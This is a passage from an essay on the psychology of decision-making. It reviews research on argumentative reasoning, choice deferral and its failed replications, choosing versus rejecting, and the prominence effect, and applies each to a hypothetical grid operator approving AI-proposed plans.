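Mercier and Sperber concede that most of their predictions also follow from other theories, and claim only to explain better why people have these habits. Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, thinks they judge earlier theories of reasoning more harshly than the evidence warrants. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have first evolved for argument, but holds that people then used it for reflection and important decisions. Mercier and Sperber agree that this is possible, but reply that the typical faults of solitary reasoning still make most sense if reasoning is mainly for argument.

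An approver needs to know whether she can learn to criticise her own reasons, but she doesn't need to settle which use came first. Evans's view allows more scope for such learning, as does the evidence from people who had to argue against their own answers.

Another psychologist, Christopher Wolfe, objected that one-sided reasoning does not even persuade well. In his experiments, people wrote one-sided essays whether or not they agreed with the position he assigned. Yet readers found an essay more convincing when it raised the other side's case and answered it. If reasoning had evolved to persuade others, people should have been better at this. Mercier and Sperber reply that writing essays is a specialised skill, and that people in conversation can wait for an objection and then answer it. They add that Wolfe gave his writers arguments for both sides, so they never had to think of any against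 their own view.

The reply implies a weakness in written approvals, because a memo justifying Plan B is much closer to an essay than to a conversation. Nobody interrupts the operator while she writes it, and the first objection may come from an inquiry, months too late for her to act on it.

### Choices with no provable answer

Psychologists who study groups distinguish problems that have a demonstrable answer from matters of judgment or taste, with many tasks somewhere in between. Nearly all the gains from discussion described above come from problems with a demonstrable answer, where one person can show another that he is wrong. Mercier and Sperber expect good arguments to prevail on other problems too, but they admit that this may not be enough for a group to reach the truth. Confidence also influences groups in matters of judgment. In one study that Trouche, Sander and Mercier cite,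 researchers could reproduce groups' answers to perceptual and general knowledge questions by combining the members' individual answers and giving more weight to the confident ones.

In the choice among the grid plans, a colleague can demonstrate to the operator that Plan A has an expected value of 75 and Plan B one of 55.4, or that a forecast is not worth a day's delay, but he cannot demonstrate how much extra risk she should accept for a given benefit. If she has already included that tradeoff in her aims, the choice becomes much more like the card problem, because he can work through the figures with her and show which plan serves those aims best. Otherwise, the group will have to agree on the tradeoff while looking at the plans, and it may simply follow its majority or its most confident member.

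Groups could favor a defensible plan even more strongly than individuals do. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments using problems that people answered differently depending on the wording. Groups that discussed such problems tended to settle on the answer with the strongest reasons behind it rather than on the average of their members' first opinions. If the most striking argument is that Plan B clearly beats the inferior Plan B2, discussion may spread it to people who had not thought of it. Checking the argument for accuracy would find no error, because B does beat B2. Somebody has to point out that this has no bearing on whether B is better than Plan A. A colleague who prefers A has the best motive to do so, as would an AI system assigned to argue for A before a human judge.

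## Do hard tradeoffs make people put off the choice?

Suppose the grid operator would approve Plan B if it were the only plan available. An AI system then adds Plan A, which she likes about as much. Under value maximisation, adding A cannot make her more inclined to approve neither plan, unless it gives her new information or makes tomorrow's forecast worth waiting for. Under the reason-based view, adding A can make her more inclined to approve neither even without those effects. The two views rarely differ this clearly. For about thirty years, experiments seemed to support the reason-based view, but that evidence is now in serious doubt.

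### Players, pens and prescriptions

The best-known test is the CD-player problem in *Choice under Conflict*. The full results also show what students would have bought if they chose not to wait.

| Players on sale | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 66% | not on sale | 34% |
| Sony at $99, top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

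When only the Sony was on sale, 66% would have bought it. When the better of two Aiwa models was also on sale, only 54% would have bought either player. With the inferior Aiwa instead, 76% would have bought a player, though almost nobody wanted the Aiwa. The 10-point rise over the Sony alone could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 24. The difference between the two pairs is more secure. When the players competed, 46% waited, compared with 24% when one was clearly worse, a difference of 22 points with an interval of roughly 8 to 36.

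Tversky and Shafir found a similar contrast when students could ask for another option. Students shown two flats or two gambles asked for another 64% of the time when each had its own advantage, and 40% of the time when one dominated the other.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, but one study reported by Shafir and colleagues used real money. In it, 80 people earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and could then swap the money for a prize worth a little over $2. Half were offered a metal pen, and 75% took it. The other half were offered either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, and only 47% took either prize. The share who kept the money, which was theirs if they did nothing, therefore rose from 25% to 53%. With 40 people in each group, the true rise could be from about 7 to 49 points.

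In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir tested this idea on family doctors. The doctors read about an arthritis patient they were about to refer to a specialist and decided whether to start him on a new drug first. They were 19 percentage points less likely to do so when two suitable drugs were available than when only one was.

### Hard to give up, or hard to tell apart?

Marketing researcher Ravi Dhar examined this question in *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option*, which reports seven studies. In the first, 190 students considered speakers, answering machines, laptops and electric shavers, and could buy one, gather information or look for other brands. Adding an equally attractive product raised the share of students who did not buy by an average of 11 percentage points, while adding an inferior one lowered it by 14.

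Students who saw two bargains might infer that bargains were common. To prevent this, Dhar had 300 other students study the same five products before they visited an imaginary shop that stocked only one or two of them. Their estimates of the chance of finding another sale did not depend on what the shop stocked. The table shows how many students left the shop to look elsewhere.

| Product | One attractive option | Plus an equally attractive one, very different | Plus an equally attractive one, slightly different | Plus an inferior one |
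|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless phone | 36% | 48% | 48% | 21% |
| Headphones | 40% | 48% | 50% | 18% |
| Laptop | 32% | 48% | 46% | 12% |
| Camera | 34% | 46% | 45% | 22% |

Dhar concluded that people put off choosing when two options are about equally attractive overall, because a slight preference could easily reverse. He did not think tradeoffs explained the pattern. If people hesitate because they hate to give up one advantage for another, they should hesitate more when the options differ more, but his students left just as often when the two products were nearly alike. In the first study, it also made no significant difference whether the products differed on two features or four. If he is right, the operator would find it as hard to choose between Plan A and an equally good near-copy as between Plan A and Plan B.

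He also asked 30 students to think aloud. Those who put off a choice between equally attractive products made about as many favorable comments on one (2.6) as on the other (2.4). Those who chose averaged 2.6 favorable comments on their choice and 1.4 on the alternative. This may be because people wait when their reasons balance, or because students who had already settled on a camera went on to praise it. For an approver, a more useful result is that students who first practised putting a money value on differences between the options showed much less of the effect, as one would expect if they had been unsure how much of one feature they would trade for another.

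Mary Frances Luce gave a different account in 1998. Some tradeoffs are upsetting as well as hard to work out. A parent who chooses a cheaper car with a worse crash record accepts a little more danger to her children to save money, and she may not want to think about that. Luce argued that people cope with such distress by keeping the status quo or continuing to search. In her experiments, people did so more often when the tradeoffs were emotionally difficult. An operator might feel the same distress about making electricity cheaper at a greater risk of cutting off a hospital, even if she knows exactly how many outages she would accept.

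### The forty replications

Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, re-examined the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants. Some replications were direct, repeating the original method, and others were conceptual, testing the same idea in a new way. They covered the three comparisons used to support the original claim: two competing options against one, two competing options against a pair in which one dominates, and difficult tradeoffs against easy ones.

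Evangelidis and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings can be replicated, and that further research would be needed to reveal a robust link between manipulating conflict and deferral. Small samples cannot explain these results, because the replications averaged 668 participants. If a second good option made 12 more people in every hundred wait, as in the CD study, an experiment that divided 668 people into two groups would detect the rise about nine times in ten, and one that divided them into three groups would detect it about three times in four. The original study had roughly an even chance of detecting it.

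Itamar Simonson wrote the 1993 statement of the reason-based view with Shafir and Tversky, and 30 years later he co-wrote the paper that questioned one of its main supports. Defenders of the view therefore can't dismiss the result as the work of opponents.

Doubts about replicability do not prove that conflict never delays a choice. The replications tested experimental manipulations of conflict, and a manipulation can fail because it produced no conflict. Scholten and Sherman's *Tradeoffs and Theory* offers a reason to expect this. Suppose one phone has 5 hours of talk time and weighs 160 grams, and another has 2 hours and weighs 70 grams. Either choice requires a large sacrifice, which should make choosing harder, but the buyer also has a strong argument for either phone, which should make it easier. If the first phone has only 2.5 hours of talk time and weighs 85 grams, she sacrifices little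 and has only weak arguments. Scholten and Sherman predicted that conflict would rise and then fall as the tradeoff grew, and their two experiments supported this prediction. An experimenter who makes a tradeoff larger could therefore increase conflict in one set of products and reduce it in another.

This may explain why the effect has been hard to reproduce, but it does little to restore the original claim, because anyone can say after a failed replication that the options were the wrong distance apart. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure conflict separately, predict which pairs of options should produce the most, and then see whether people put off choosing between those pairs. The thinking-aloud study, which had 30 students, came closest to doing this.

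The failure leaves much less support for the claim that adding an inferior option changes whether people choose at all. Such an option does reliably change which of the others people choose when they compare figures in a table, as the large registered test of the attraction effect found. Adding Plan B2 could therefore still tilt the operator towards B, but it can't be relied on to make her decide sooner.

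Two related claims have also weakened. One is choice overload, the idea that a large range makes people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they chose. Todd and two co-authors combined 63 conditions from published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants, and found an average effect of practically zero. Results varied a good deal between experiments, and the researchers could not identify conditions sufficient to produce overload. The other is Dhar and Simonson's 2003 argument that the freedom to choose nothing draws people away mainly from compromise options, because people who pick them are often only avoiding a decision. Evangelidis has since reported nine preregistered replications in a commentary due to appear in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. They supported only some of the original hypotheses, and the people who chose nothing did not come systematically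 from any particular option. Giving the operator a "none of these" button should therefore not be expected to take more support from Plan B than from Plan A.

### Important decisions

People may postpone a decision for reasons unrelated to how the options compare. Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, asked 200 Americans to imagine a letter from their employer describing one popular retirement savings plan that seemed to suit them. They could join it or look at other plans on a website and decide later. When the decision affected 80% of their retirement income, 87% put it off, compared with 69% when it affected 3%.

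People should search for longer when more money is at stake, so this result doesn't by itself show a mistake. In a second experiment, 302 people were told that they could switch plans or quit at any time, which removed most of that reason to wait. Joining at once would not have reduced their flexibility, and waiting would have meant saving somewhat less, but 79% still put off the decision about 80% of their income, compared with 65% for the smaller one. In further experiments, importance increased deferral when the product might sell out, and when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. This happened whether or not the options were in conflict, but importance made no difference when one option was clearly dominant.

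Krijnen and colleagues conclude that people treat importance itself as a signal to wait, because they believe important decisions should take time. The first two experiments do not fully separate importance from difficulty, since people also expected the 80% decision to be harder. On average, they rated its difficulty 72 out of 100, compared with 50 for the 3% decision. But they gave these ratings before seeing the plan, so they cannot have been reacting to a tradeoff between options.

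If people in a control room have the same habit, managers may encourage delay without meaning to. In a small survey by Krijnen and colleagues, 75 of 100 people thought a talk on the importance of retirement saving would make employees more likely to enrol, and nobody thought it would make them less likely. A manager who reminds approvers how much depends on their decision probably also expects the reminder to help, but it may delay the decision. Every decision about the grid is important, so the operator could put off easy choices as well as hard ones, unless one plan was plainly the best.

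### Staying with the present arrangement

The tendency to keep the status quo has held up better than the effect of conflict. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's problems in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. In one problem, people imagine inheriting money and choose how to invest it. Some read that the money came as cash, while others read that much of it was already in one of the investments and would cost almost nothing to move. If only the merits of the investments mattered, the form of the inheritance should not affect the choice.

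It did, and so did similar details in problems about dividing a budget and choosing between college jobs. In the fourth problem, about the color of a car, Xiao and colleagues found no substantial support for the bias. This may be because buyers usually know which color they like and don't need to rely on the status quo to decide, but the study did not set out to test that explanation.

People also show this pattern with their own money. Xiao and colleagues cite a study of car insurance in two American states. Drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. Drivers in New Jersey had a limited right unless they paid more, and only 20% bought the full one. Any other differences between the drivers could hardly explain a gap of 55 points. In another survey of about 1,500 electricity customers, roughly 60% preferred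 the combination of price and reliability they already had, whether their supply was good or bad.

This could happen for several reasons. People may weigh what they would lose by changing more heavily than what they would gain, dislike the regret that follows a change, or reasonably trust an arrangement that has worked so far. The participants who imagined already working at one of the colleges might have assumed they knew more about it than about the others. None of these reasons requires conflict between the new options. Plan C therefore has an advantage even before an approver reads A or B, simply because it is how the grid runs now. To measure that advantage, a supervisor could give some operators the same three plans without saying which one is in force.

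Berens and Funke (2020), in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, treat postponing a choice and refusing both options as separate forms of avoidance, but experiments do not always distinguish the two. In the pen study, a person who kept her $1.50 might have been undecided, or she might have preferred the money.

### When the evidence comes too slowly

Theorists have built models of deferral around the older findings, and some of their ideas do not depend on those findings being right. The simplest starting point is the logit, a standard model in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to its weight. If Plan B has a weight of 2 and approving nothing has a weight of 1, the operator will approve nothing one time in three. Adding Plan A, also with a weight of 2, lowers that to one time in five, and adding a third plan could not raise it.

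*The Decision-Conflict Logit* (Gerasimou, 2020) lets the weight of not choosing depend on which options are available. If adding Plan A made the decision hard enough to raise this weight from 1 to 4, the total weight would be 8 and the operator would approve nothing half the time. The model can therefore describe a rise in deferral, and its special cases limit which patterns it allows. But the extra weight represents difficulty only if we can show that difficulty caused it. If adding Plan A does not make people wait, the weight stays at 1 and the ordinary logit is enough.

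*The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) instead describes what might happen from moment to moment. The operator's attention moves between benefit and safety. Evidence for Plan A builds up while she thinks about benefit, and evidence for Plan B while she thinks about safety. She approves the first plan whose total reaches a threshold. If neither has reached it when her time or patience runs out, she defers. This may happen because both plans are poor, so their totals grow slowly, or because each total slows the other's growth.

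The model does not need the second possibility, so the idea of a time limit could still be right even if conflict does not increase deferral. If the two totals grew independently, a second good plan could only make it more likely that one of them reached the threshold in time. An extra option can increase deferral in the model only if evidence for one option suppresses the other. Bhatia and Mullett tested the general idea in an experiment in which people chose both with and without the freedom to defer, and found the predicted relationships between deferral and decision time. They had also shown that their model could reproduce eight earlier findings. The first was the difference between competing and dominated pairs, which the 40 replications put in doubt, and at least two more came from Dhar and Simonson's 2003 paper. Reproducing those findings is no longer much evidence for the model,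 so the case for it depends more on the new experiment.

A small study suggests that poor options are a more common cause of delay than hard tradeoffs. Su (2023), in a conference poster titled *Decide To Defer*, reports that people deferred more when the options were low in value, when they were similar in value, and early in the experiment. The average value of the options predicted deferral best. The people willing to defer also did so faster when the options were poor. This doesn't fit a simple time-limit explanation, because they seem to have rejected the options before time ran out. Individuals varied greatly, with 28 rarely deferring and 17 deferring on more than about a fifth of choices. Forty-five people are too few to settle the matter, but value maximisation predicts the main result, since a sensible person keeps looking when no option is good enough.

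Dhar and Nowlis's *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five studies in which time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high but not when it was low. Their explanation is that hurried people stop weighing one attribute against another and use a simpler rule, such as taking whichever option is best on one attribute. The finding predates the 40 replications and relies on the same sort of contrast between easy and hard choices. If it is right, a supervisor who gives an operator a deadline will get more approvals, but partly because the operator will ignore the tradeoff she was there to judge.

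### What an approver's "not yet" can show

The operator's "not yet" does not show that A and B were too hard to choose between, although a supervisor who has read the older literature will probably conclude that. The operator may think that neither plan is good enough, or that a decision affecting a whole city should not be made in an afternoon. The operator may also prefer the grid as it is, expect tomorrow's forecast to help, or often put things off. The delay is not a sign of care either, since people in the retirement experiments waited even when waiting had no advantage over joining at once.

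To narrow this down, the supervisor could ask the operator whether she would approve Plan A if it were the only plan, and then the same about Plan B. If she says no to both, the problem is with the plans or her standards, and another request to the AI systems may be worthwhile. If she says yes to both, she should explain what she expects to learn by waiting and how it could change her choice. An operator who would approve either plan alone, expects to learn nothing and still approves neither is violating value maximisation. She might answer differently with a real plan in front of her, so saying yes to both is a reason to look harder at the delay, but doesn't prove that it was a mistake.

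Comparing operators who see one plan with operators who see two would avoid that problem, but few organisations make enough decisions on similar plans to detect even a rise in delays as large as the one in the CD study. If a control room has three or four more delays after its AI system starts to offer alternatives, that is almost no evidence about the cause.

Evangelidis and colleagues have removed most of the support for having an AI system send an approver only the plan it ranks highest. Designers may still do this if they act on the old finding and expect competing plans to keep her from deciding. The danger is that an approver who sees only one plan loses her best way of noticing what it sacrifices, and has to rely on the system to make a tradeoff that she was supposed to make herself.

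## Does it matter whether people are asked to choose or to reject?

The grid operator's supervisor could ask her which plan to strike out instead of which to approve. If only plans A and B are left, these are the same decision, but Shafir (1993) predicted in *Choosing versus rejecting* that people would treat them differently. He argued that people give more weight to an option's merits when choosing and to its faults when rejecting. Plan A has the larger benefit and the larger risk, so it gives the operator a stronger reason than plan B does both to approve it and to strike it out.

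Shafir based this on the compatibility principle, which holds that people give more weight to information that resembles the answer they must give. The principle began in research on simple reactions, where people press a left-hand key faster for a circle on the left of a screen than for one on the right. Chen (2015), in *Selection Versus Rejection*, describes a similar result for judgments. People relied more on the previous year's market values when predicting companies' market values, and more on the previous year's ranks when predicting their ranks.

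### The two parents

In Shafir's best-known problem, 170 students imagined serving on a jury that had to give one parent sole custody of a child. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work travel and minor health problems. Shafir called options like B "enriched" and options like A "impoverished", though "mixed" and "plain" are easier to remember.

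| | Award custody | Deny custody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A (plain) | 36% | 45% | 81% |
| Parent B (mixed) | 64% | 55% | 119% |

In one group, 64% of students would have given B custody, while 55% of the other group would have denied it, leaving 45% in B's favor. If the two questions were equivalent, the shares giving and denying custody to each parent should have added up to about 100%, but B's added up to 119%. With about 85 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 19-point difference in B's support runs from roughly 4 to 34 points.

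Shafir found the same pattern in seven other problems about holidays, university courses, ice cream, election candidates and lotteries. The mixed option's total was between 110% and 125% in all eight.

### Two attempts to repeat it

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the custody problem as one of 28 findings tested in many countries. The project had 15,305 participants, and about half of its 125 samples received each problem. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, notes that the custody result was the opposite of Shafir's. Only three of the 28 findings reversed, and this was by far the largest reversal.

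Shafir replied that the project had used only one of his eight problems, had not varied the order of the parents, and had used descriptions whose meaning might have changed since the 1990s. According to the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated*, findings that failed to replicate in the project varied little between samples, so Shafir's result is unlikely to depend on the country or the kind of participant. But his point about changed meanings is hard to dismiss, because every sample came from the same few years and a change in attitudes since 1993 could have affected them all.

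Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, dealt with the first two complaints. In a preregistered replication, they gave all eight problems to 1,026 Americans online and varied the order of the options. In the custody problem, 54.3% of those asked to award custody chose the mixed parent, as did 47.5% of those asked to deny it, a total of 101.8%. Two lottery problems gave results similar to Shafir's, the election problem and a problem with three lotteries gave opposite results, and the other four showed no clear effect. The average effect was d = −0.01 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.38 in the original studies.

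That average rules out a general tendency of any practical size. But it combines sizeable effects in opposite directions, so whether people were asked to choose or to reject did sometimes matter.

### Magnifying the lead

In 1995 Yoav Ganzach had already reported the reverse of Shafir's result: people favored the mixed option more when rejecting than when choosing. Two years later, Douglas Wedell offered an explanation for the opposite effects. He noticed that the mixed option was generally the more popular option in Shafir's problems and the less popular in Ganzach's. His accentuation hypothesis says that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between the options when they choose. Choosing therefore increases the lead of the more popular option.

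Results like Shafir's and Ganzach's can arise without anyone paying special attention to merits or faults. Suppose 70% of people pick the leading option when asked to choose, but only 60% keep it when asked to reject. The leading option is then chosen by 70% and rejected by 40%, for a total of 110%, while the other option is chosen by 30% and rejected by 60%, for a total of 90%. This looks like Shafir's result if the leading option is the mixed one and like Ganzach's if it is the plain one.

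The replication supports this account. The table lists its seven two-option problems in order of how many people chose the mixed option. The last column shows what the total would have been if 24% of the people asked to reject an option had misread the question and named the one they wanted to keep.

| Problem | Chose the mixed option | Rejected it | Total | Shafir's total in 1993 | Total if 24% misread |
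|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election candidate | 9.3% | 70.9% | 80.2% | 113% | 80.5% |
| Holiday | 44.4% | 51.4% | 95.8% | 115% | 97.3% |
| Custody | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% | 119% | 102.1% |
| University course | 54.5% | 40.6% | 95.1% | 110% | 102.2% |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 46.9% | 103.3% | 117% | 103.1% |
| First lottery | 81.7% | 31.3% | 113.0% | 125% | 115.2% |
| Second lottery | 85.2% | 33.4% | 118.6% | 117% | 116.9% |

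The total is well below 100% where few people wanted the mixed option and well above 100% where most did. Chandrashekar and colleagues found the same relationship when they used participants' ratings of how good each option was.

### Justification or confusion

Wedell's explanation, like the reason-based view, is about justification. But accentuation could also occur simply because people make more mistakes when they reject. In the second lottery problem, 14.8% of people would have rejected the mixed option if they had all answered accurately. If 24% of them named the wrong lottery, 31.7% would appear to reject it (0.76 × 14.8 + 0.24 × 85.2), close to the actual 33.4%. The same error rate comes within about two points of six of the seven totals. This close match is partly built in, because 24% is the rate that fits these data best, but the same rate had to fit all seven problems. The match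 would be equally good if about half of the people asked to reject had answered at random.

Ganzach suggests that paid online participants put less effort into reading the problems than Shafir's Princeton students did, and so made more errors when the question was harder. This would explain why accentuation was so clear in the replication, but not Shafir's own results. With a 24% error rate, the total for the custody problem in 1993 would have been about 107%, but it was 119%.

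Chen's seven experiments help separate confusion from other causes. Some participants misunderstood the negative question, and the effect shrank when the instructions emphasised what people had to do. But it did not disappear, so misreading is not the whole explanation. Chen concluded that keeping a rejection task in mind takes effort, which leaves people less able to tell the options apart. Neither a deadline nor a compulsory wait before answering changed the effect.

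The effect was absent when students in a laboratory said their thoughts aloud. Wedell could argue that having to voice their reasons made the students feel an equal need for justification in both tasks. Chen's account explains the result just as easily, since students who talk through a decision are more likely to notice that they are answering the wrong question.

### New descriptions of the parents

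In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) tested the suggestion that the descriptions had aged. They first asked people to rate each parental attribute from −5 to 5. Several of the plain parent's attributes, which Shafir had intended to be neutral, now seemed clearly good. Average working hours scored 2.0, a reasonable rapport with the child 2.4 and a relatively stable social life 2.6. These attributes give jurors good reasons to award the plain parent custody, so the problem no longer compares a mixed option with a neutral one.

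They then wrote two new versions and tested them in preregistered studies. In the first, the plain parent was not great at telling jokes and had not finished college, among other minor matters. The mixed parent had a good income, light working hours and a fairly close relationship with the child, but drank most nights and was lax about household rules. Of those asked to award custody, 71% awarded it to the mixed parent, and of those asked to deny it, 57% denied it to the mixed parent, a total of 128%. The second version kept Shafir's original mixed parent and changed only the plain one. The percentages were 67% and 52%, which add up to 119%, the same total as in 1993.

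Accentuation also predicts totals above 100% here, because the mixed parent was more popular overall. But it does not predict that a majority would deny that parent custody, because less attention or more guessing can eliminate a lead but not reverse it. In the first new version, 57% denied the mixed parent custody, with a confidence interval of about 51% to 63%, just above an even split. Misreading could produce that figure only if two thirds of the group had misread the question, and Shafir and Cheek had removed people who failed an attention check. This is the best recent evidence that faults sometimes count for more when people reject than when they choose, although the second version's 52% could easily reflect an even split.

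This evidence still comes from only one of the eight problems. Shafir and Cheek no longer have the attribute ratings from the original research, so nobody can check how much opinions have changed. They also say that the original custody problem did not reproduce the original result when they ran it in 2021. A public atlas of replications lists no independent attempt to repeat their new versions, possibly just because nobody has tried.

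Shafir's election problem can separate the two theories, although Ganzach thinks none of the original problems can, because the mixed option was the more attractive one in each. In the election problem, 21% of Shafir's students chose the mixed candidate and 92% rejected him, a total of 113%. For an unpopular mixed option, compatibility predicts a total above 100% and accentuation predicts a total below it. The 1993 result favored compatibility, and the replication's total of 80% favored accentuation. Accentuation has the better record so far, because Ganzach lists five sets of results, including the reversal in *Many Labs 2*, that it explains and compatibility does not. He calls for a preregistered experiment with unpopular mixed options to settle the matter.

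### Picking a plan or striking plans out

The evidence no longer supports asking control room operators to strike plans out as a way to prevent reckless approvals, or to pick a winner as a way to prevent timid ones. Both ideas follow from Shafir's original findings, which suggested that people look for faults when they reject. Whether the wording helps or hurts Plan A seems to depend mostly on how popular A already is. If most operators prefer A, asking them to strike out a plan could reduce its support somewhat, as Shafir would predict. If most prefer B, the same request could increase A's support and so make approvals less cautious.

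She also can't rely on Shafir and Cheek's success with new descriptions, because they got that result by selecting attributes that people had already rated as good, bad or neutral. The benefits and risks of an operator's plans depend on the grid, and nobody adjusts them to make Plan B neutral.

The replication and Chen's experiments do support a more modest suggestion. If rejecting makes people less accurate, a supervisor should have the operator name the plan she wants. The case is weaker for a trained operator than for someone reading about imaginary parents for a small fee, since the operator knows the plans and has much more reason to read the question properly. But the change takes no extra effort, and confusing the button that keeps a plan with the one that removes it would be a serious mistake.

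Rejecting options is still useful when an AI system has written 20 plans and most are plainly unsuitable. This task differs from most of these experiments, in which rejecting one option settled the choice. Only one of Shafir's problems had more than two options. It asked people to reject two of three lotteries, one at a time, and the replication found the opposite of his result. The final decision between the last two or three plans should probably be made by choosing one rather than rejecting the others.

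The wording may also affect how sure an operator feels. In studies with 4,151 participants, *Rejecting a bad option feels like choosing a good one* found that people were more confident when the question suited the options, such as when they chose the more attractive of two faces or rejected the less attractive one. They also expected more people to agree with them. An operator who rejects the worse of two poor plans may therefore feel too sure of the remaining plan and expect her reviewers to agree. Before the plan goes ahead, the control software could show her its name and main risk and ask her to confirm that she wants it. This would also catch cases where she misread the question.

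## Does the easiest attribute to justify override people's own valuations?

Approving a plan and striking one out are both ways of choosing. The supervisor could instead use matching and ask the operator what benefit would make Plan B exactly as good as Plan A. If the operator were a value maximiser, she would apply the tradeoff implied by her answer when she later chose between two finished plans. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that most people instead tend to choose whichever option is better on the more important attribute, known as the prominent attribute. On a power grid that is probably safety, which is also the easiest attribute to cite at an inquiry.

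### Baseball players and gift packages

*Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974) describes the original experiments, which appeared in a journal the following year. In the first, 41 students at the University of Michigan read about two baseball players, one with a better batting average and the other with more home runs. One of the four figures was missing, and each student filled in the number that would make the players equally valuable to their teams. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, the students ranked the same two players along with two others.

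Of the 41 students, 22 ranked the better batter ahead both times, and 6 ranked the home-run hitter ahead both times. If the students had been indifferent and ranked the matched players at random, each count would have been about 10. The gap was wider, at 26 to 5, for two teams, one with the better record against the league leaders and the other with the better record against the bottom team.

Slovic then had 101 students at the University of Oregon match ten pairs of options and choose between the options in each pair. The students also divided 100 points between the two attributes in each pair to show which mattered more. On average, 78% of their choices went to the option that was better on the attribute they had rated higher. The figure was highest, at 88%, for gift packages of cash and coupons. For example, a student who said that $10 in cash with a $32 coupon book was worth as much as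 $20 in cash with an $18 book had valued a dollar of cash at $1.40 in coupons. That valuation already allowed for her preference for cash, yet students who had matched packages this way still usually chose the one with more of whatever they rated higher. When the students chose again a week later, 80% of their answers were the same, so they were not choosing at random.

### Weights that change with the question

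Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, reprinted 2012), gave this pattern a mathematical form. Suppose an option has an amount x of the prominent attribute and an amount y of the other. In a simple version of their model, its value in a given task t is

V(x, y) = a_t · u(x) + b_t · v(y)

where u and v convert the amounts into value, and a_t and b_t are the weights of the two attributes. In ordinary value maximisation the weights are the same in every task. In contingent weighting they may differ, and the prominence effect means that the ratio a/b is higher in choice than in matching.

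In their highway-safety problem, a ministry is considering two programs to reduce road casualties. Program X would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, while Program Y would leave 570 and cost $12 million. X avoids 70 more casualties for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 each. Anyone who chooses X is willing to pay at least that much to avoid a casualty, and anyone who chooses Y is willing to pay at most that much. About two thirds of people chose X.

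Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and had to fill it in. Someone who wrote $40 million for X's cost, for example, would be willing to pay $28 million more than Y's cost to avoid 70 casualties, or $400,000 each. X would therefore be too expensive for her at its real price of $55 million. Only about one person in twenty gave an answer that implied a preference for X.

If w is the value in millions of dollars that someone places on avoiding one casualty, she prefers X when 70w is more than 43, that is, when w is above 0.614. The same person could have a w of 0.4 when matching and 0.7 when choosing. The model can represent both answers, but it gives no grounds for deciding which is her true valuation. A ministry still has good reason to use a single rate, because varying the rate between decisions will probably lead to more casualties for the same money. For example,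 if another road scheme could avoid casualties at $400,000 each, the extra $43 million would avoid about 107 of them instead of 70.

Slovic's earlier experiments show how many people give the prominent attribute more weight when choosing than when matching, but not how much more. His two options were exactly balanced at the weights a person used for matching, so even a 1% rise in the prominent attribute's relative weight would lead her to take the prominent option every time. In the highway problem, by contrast, a person's valuation had to exceed a fixed price for her to choose the prominent option.

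### Safer treatments and cheaper ones

The largest tests with an obvious practical use are in medicine. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) reports preregistered experiments with 1,217 Swedish adults and 126 members of an international society for specialists in health-care priorities. In the first case, about 1,000 adults had cancer and would die within a year without treatment. One treatment cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients at once. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost per patient that would make the two treatments equally attractive. In the second case, about 300 people were in severe pain from a slipped disc, and the riskier treatment paralysed 2% of them. Later in the survey, participants saw both cases again with their own figures filled in and had to choose between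 the treatments.

| Group and case | Usable valuations | Chose the safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Public, cancer | 660 of 1,217 | 90% |
| Public, slipped disc | 844 of 1,217 | 94% |
| Experts, cancer | 107 of 126 | 81% |
| Experts, slipped disc | 113 of 126 | 86% |

Overall, the public chose the safer treatment 92% of the time and the experts 84% of the time, although they had said the cheaper one was just as good. Most of the experts had worked on priority setting, and their answers were almost the same as those of the experts who had not.

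The many unusable valuations weaken the result for the public. Persson and colleagues left out anyone whose price for the safer treatment was no higher than the price of the riskier one. Taken literally, these answers mean that people would pay nothing extra to prevent ten deaths in a thousand. Most of these people were probably protesting against putting a price on health, which is common in such surveys, and nobody knows how they would have chosen at a price they accepted. Counting all of them as showing no prominence effect lowers the share of the public who showed it to about 49% in the cancer case and 65% in the other. The same calculation gives 69% and 77% for the experts, who gave far fewer unusable answers.

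The safer treatment also carried no risk in either case. "Nobody dies" is an unusually good reason for a choice, and Persson and colleagues accept that the effect might be weaker if the treatments had risks of 1% and 2%. This limits how far an operator can apply the figures to Plans A and B, since both can fail and only Plan C adds no risk to the grid.

### Whom to save

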